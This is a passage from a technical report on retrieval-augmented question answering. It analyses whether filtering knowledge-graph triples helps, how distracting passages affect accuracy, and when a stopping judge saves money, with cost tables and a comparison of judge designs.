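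The main filtering experiment used four of the models and put 50 triples in each prompt. Canedo kept the answer path and gradually replaced everything else with triples from an unrelated question. Average F1 went from 0.579 to 0.583, with an interval for the change from −0.019 to +0.031. F1 also showed no measurable change on the 48 questions that the models couldn't answer from memory, so the models weren't using existing knowledge to make up for the unrelated triples. Replacing the whole context, including the answer path, lowered F1 from 0.627 to 0.231 when the prompt let the model use its own knowledge, and from 0.579 to 0.005 when it didn't.

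The experiment tests filtering less directly than it seems, because both versions of the prompt contained many unneeded facts. The original 50 triples included many about nearby entities, which Canedo counted as relevant because they came from the same part of the graph as the question. For a question about Chazelle's birthplace, the change would be like replacing facts about his other films with facts about a Korean university. If facts on the same topic are more distracting than unrelated ones, the original prompt already contained the more distracting kind.

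Another experiment more closely resembles filtering. On 77 questions, Canedo gave the models either the answer path alone or the path padded to 25 or 50 triples. F1 was 0.752, 0.737 and 0.730, respectively. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the data can't rule out a loss of several points from padding. In a separate test, going from 50 to 200 triples changed F1 by only 0.007.

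The evidence that distractors lower accuracy is stronger for passages of text. In the Stop-RAG test on 2WikiMultihopQA, ten rounds of retrieval found 88% of the supporting documents and the trained controller found 83%, yet the controller's answers were 3.3 points more accurate, probably because of the extra text that ten rounds brought in. Ren and colleagues tested the effect of noise more directly by replacing some of the top five passages with ones ranked around 1,000th. TRIO's exact match on MuSiQue fell from 18.6% to 17.1% with one passage replaced and to 13.5% with three. Some of that drop could come from losing useful evidence in the replaced passages.

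A triple states one fact, while a passage contains many names and dates that a model can mistake for the answer. Canedo's models were also far stronger than the 8-billion-parameter models in the text studies. Either difference could explain why distractors seemed harmless with triples but harmful with text, and no experiment here varies input format and model strength separately.

We can estimate from Canedo's figures how accurate a filter would need to be. Suppose that cutting 50 triples down to the answer path raises F1 by 0.022, from 0.730 to 0.752. Losing the path lowers F1 by about 0.40, even when the model can fall back on its memory. The gain and loss would cancel out if the filter lost the path on 0.022 ÷ 0.40, or about 6%, of questions. The hypothetical judge from the comparison with human labels, whose agreement with assessors resembles GPT-4o's, would lose at least one of two necessary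 passages 46% of the time. Losing part of a path may do less harm than losing all of it, but 46% is so far above 6% that a filter with similar error rates would almost certainly lower F1 here.

When graph facts already fit in the prompt, keeping doubtful ones seems better than deleting them. This doesn't apply to systems such as Think-on-Graph, which need scores to decide where to search next. Filtering can also save money by shortening the prompt, and it may improve the evidence shown to users. In Canedo's main experiment, the share of cited triples that appeared in the prompt fell from 91.4% to 88.8% as unrelated facts replaced nearby ones.

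### When a stopping judge pays for itself

A stopping judge saves money when:

judge calls × cost per judge call < rounds saved × cost per round

Prices vary too much for one answer to fit every pipeline, so this comparison assumes that the answering model costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. Each round uses 3,000 input tokens, 100 output tokens and a $0.0005 search, for a total of $0.004. A separate call to the same model for a verdict uses 2,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens, which costs $0.0025. A small trained judge is assumed to cost $0.0001 per call.

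With these prices and the round counts from the Stop-RAG test, the costs and savings per 1,000 questions, compared with always running ten rounds, are:

| Judge and dataset | Judge calls per question | Cost of judging | Rounds saved per question | Saved on rounds | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering model, 2WikiMultihopQA | 5.0 | $12.50 | 5.0 | $20.00 | $7.50 |
| Answering model, MuSiQue | 7.6 | $19.00 | 2.4 | $9.60 | −$9.40 |
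| Trained controller, 2WikiMultihopQA | 5.1 | $0.51 | 4.9 | $19.60 | $19.09 |
| Trained controller, MuSiQue | 8.6 | $0.86 | 1.4 | $5.60 | $4.74 |

(The cost of judging is slightly too high, since the pipeline needs no verdict after the tenth round.)

The same self-judging prompt saves money on 2WikiMultihopQA but loses money on MuSiQue. A judge that runs once per round breaks even when the cost of a verdict divided by the cost of a round equals the number of rounds saved divided by the number run. For self-stopping, this break-even ratio is 1.0 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 0.32 on MuSiQue. In Luo's audit of Search-R1, the judge saved 3.7% of searches, so a verdict would have had to cost less than about 4% of the cost of a search round to save money.

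A builder can make self-judging much cheaper by having one call return both the draft and the verdict. If the verdict adds 20 output tokens, it costs $0.0001, the same as the small trained judge. Self-stopping then saves money on both datasets. But small models sometimes judge less accurately when a single call asks for several things.

Short replies also reduce running time. On two L40S GPUs, TRIO took 80 seconds per 100 questions and Search-R1 took 90, even though TRIO runs a separate judge. TRIO's three models write only a few words each, while Search-R1 writes out its reasoning. Relevance scoring can increase computation because it requires verdicts on individual passages, and comparing each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls.

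Whether a judge is worth its cost can depend on the baseline. If always running five rounds would have been as accurate as self-stopping on 2WikiMultihopQA, the judge would save no rounds and the $12.50 would be wasted. A builder should therefore test a few fixed budgets before paying for a judge.

Accuracy can easily matter more than any of these savings. Including it gives:

net benefit per question = rounds saved × cost per round − judge calls × cost per judge call + change in accuracy × cost of a wrong answer

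If a wrong answer costs the user $1, a one-point drop in accuracy costs $10 per 1,000 questions, more than self-stopping saves on 2WikiMultihopQA. The trained controller's 3.3-point gain on that dataset would be worth $33, more than the $19.09 it saves. At $1 per wrong answer, CuriousLLM's early stops would cost $16 to $34 per 1,000 questions in lost accuracy.

### Judges side by side

| Judge | Calls | Training data | Access needed | Known failures |
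|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, prompted | None extra if combined with the draft, otherwise one per round | None | Text replies | Accepts its own mistakes; often no more accurate than a fixed budget |
| Separate general model | One per round | None | Text replies from a second model | Shares some errors; may be stricter or more lenient than the builder expects |
| Trained judge in the loop (Stop-RAG, SIM-RAG, TRIO) | One per round, usually to a small model | Thousands of snapshots from searches with known answers | Text replies from the answering model, and a place to run the judge | May fail when the answering model or search engine changes; thresholds may not hold on new questions |
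| Trained classifier before the search (Adaptive-RAG) | One small call per question | Questions with known answers, each tried three ways | Text of the question | Can't respond to a failed search |
| Rule based on token probabilities (TASR, mean entropy) | None extra for TASR, about one for mean entropy | 100 labelled questions per model for TASR; a labelled training set for mean entropy | Token probabilities | Confident mistakes; may call for a search on nearly every hard question |
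| Fixed budget | None | A few labelled questions to choose the number of rounds | None | Wastes rounds on easy questions and adds distracting text |

Producing the labels for a trained judge can take more work than training it. Stop-RAG needs ten rounds of retrieval and 80 sampled answers for each training question. Ren and colleagues sampled about 800,000 answers to label evidence for TRIO's judge, then trained it in 12.6 GPU-hours on H100s. Neither method needed human annotation beyond the datasets' existing reference answers. But a developer who upgrades the answering model or the search engine may have to produce the labels again.
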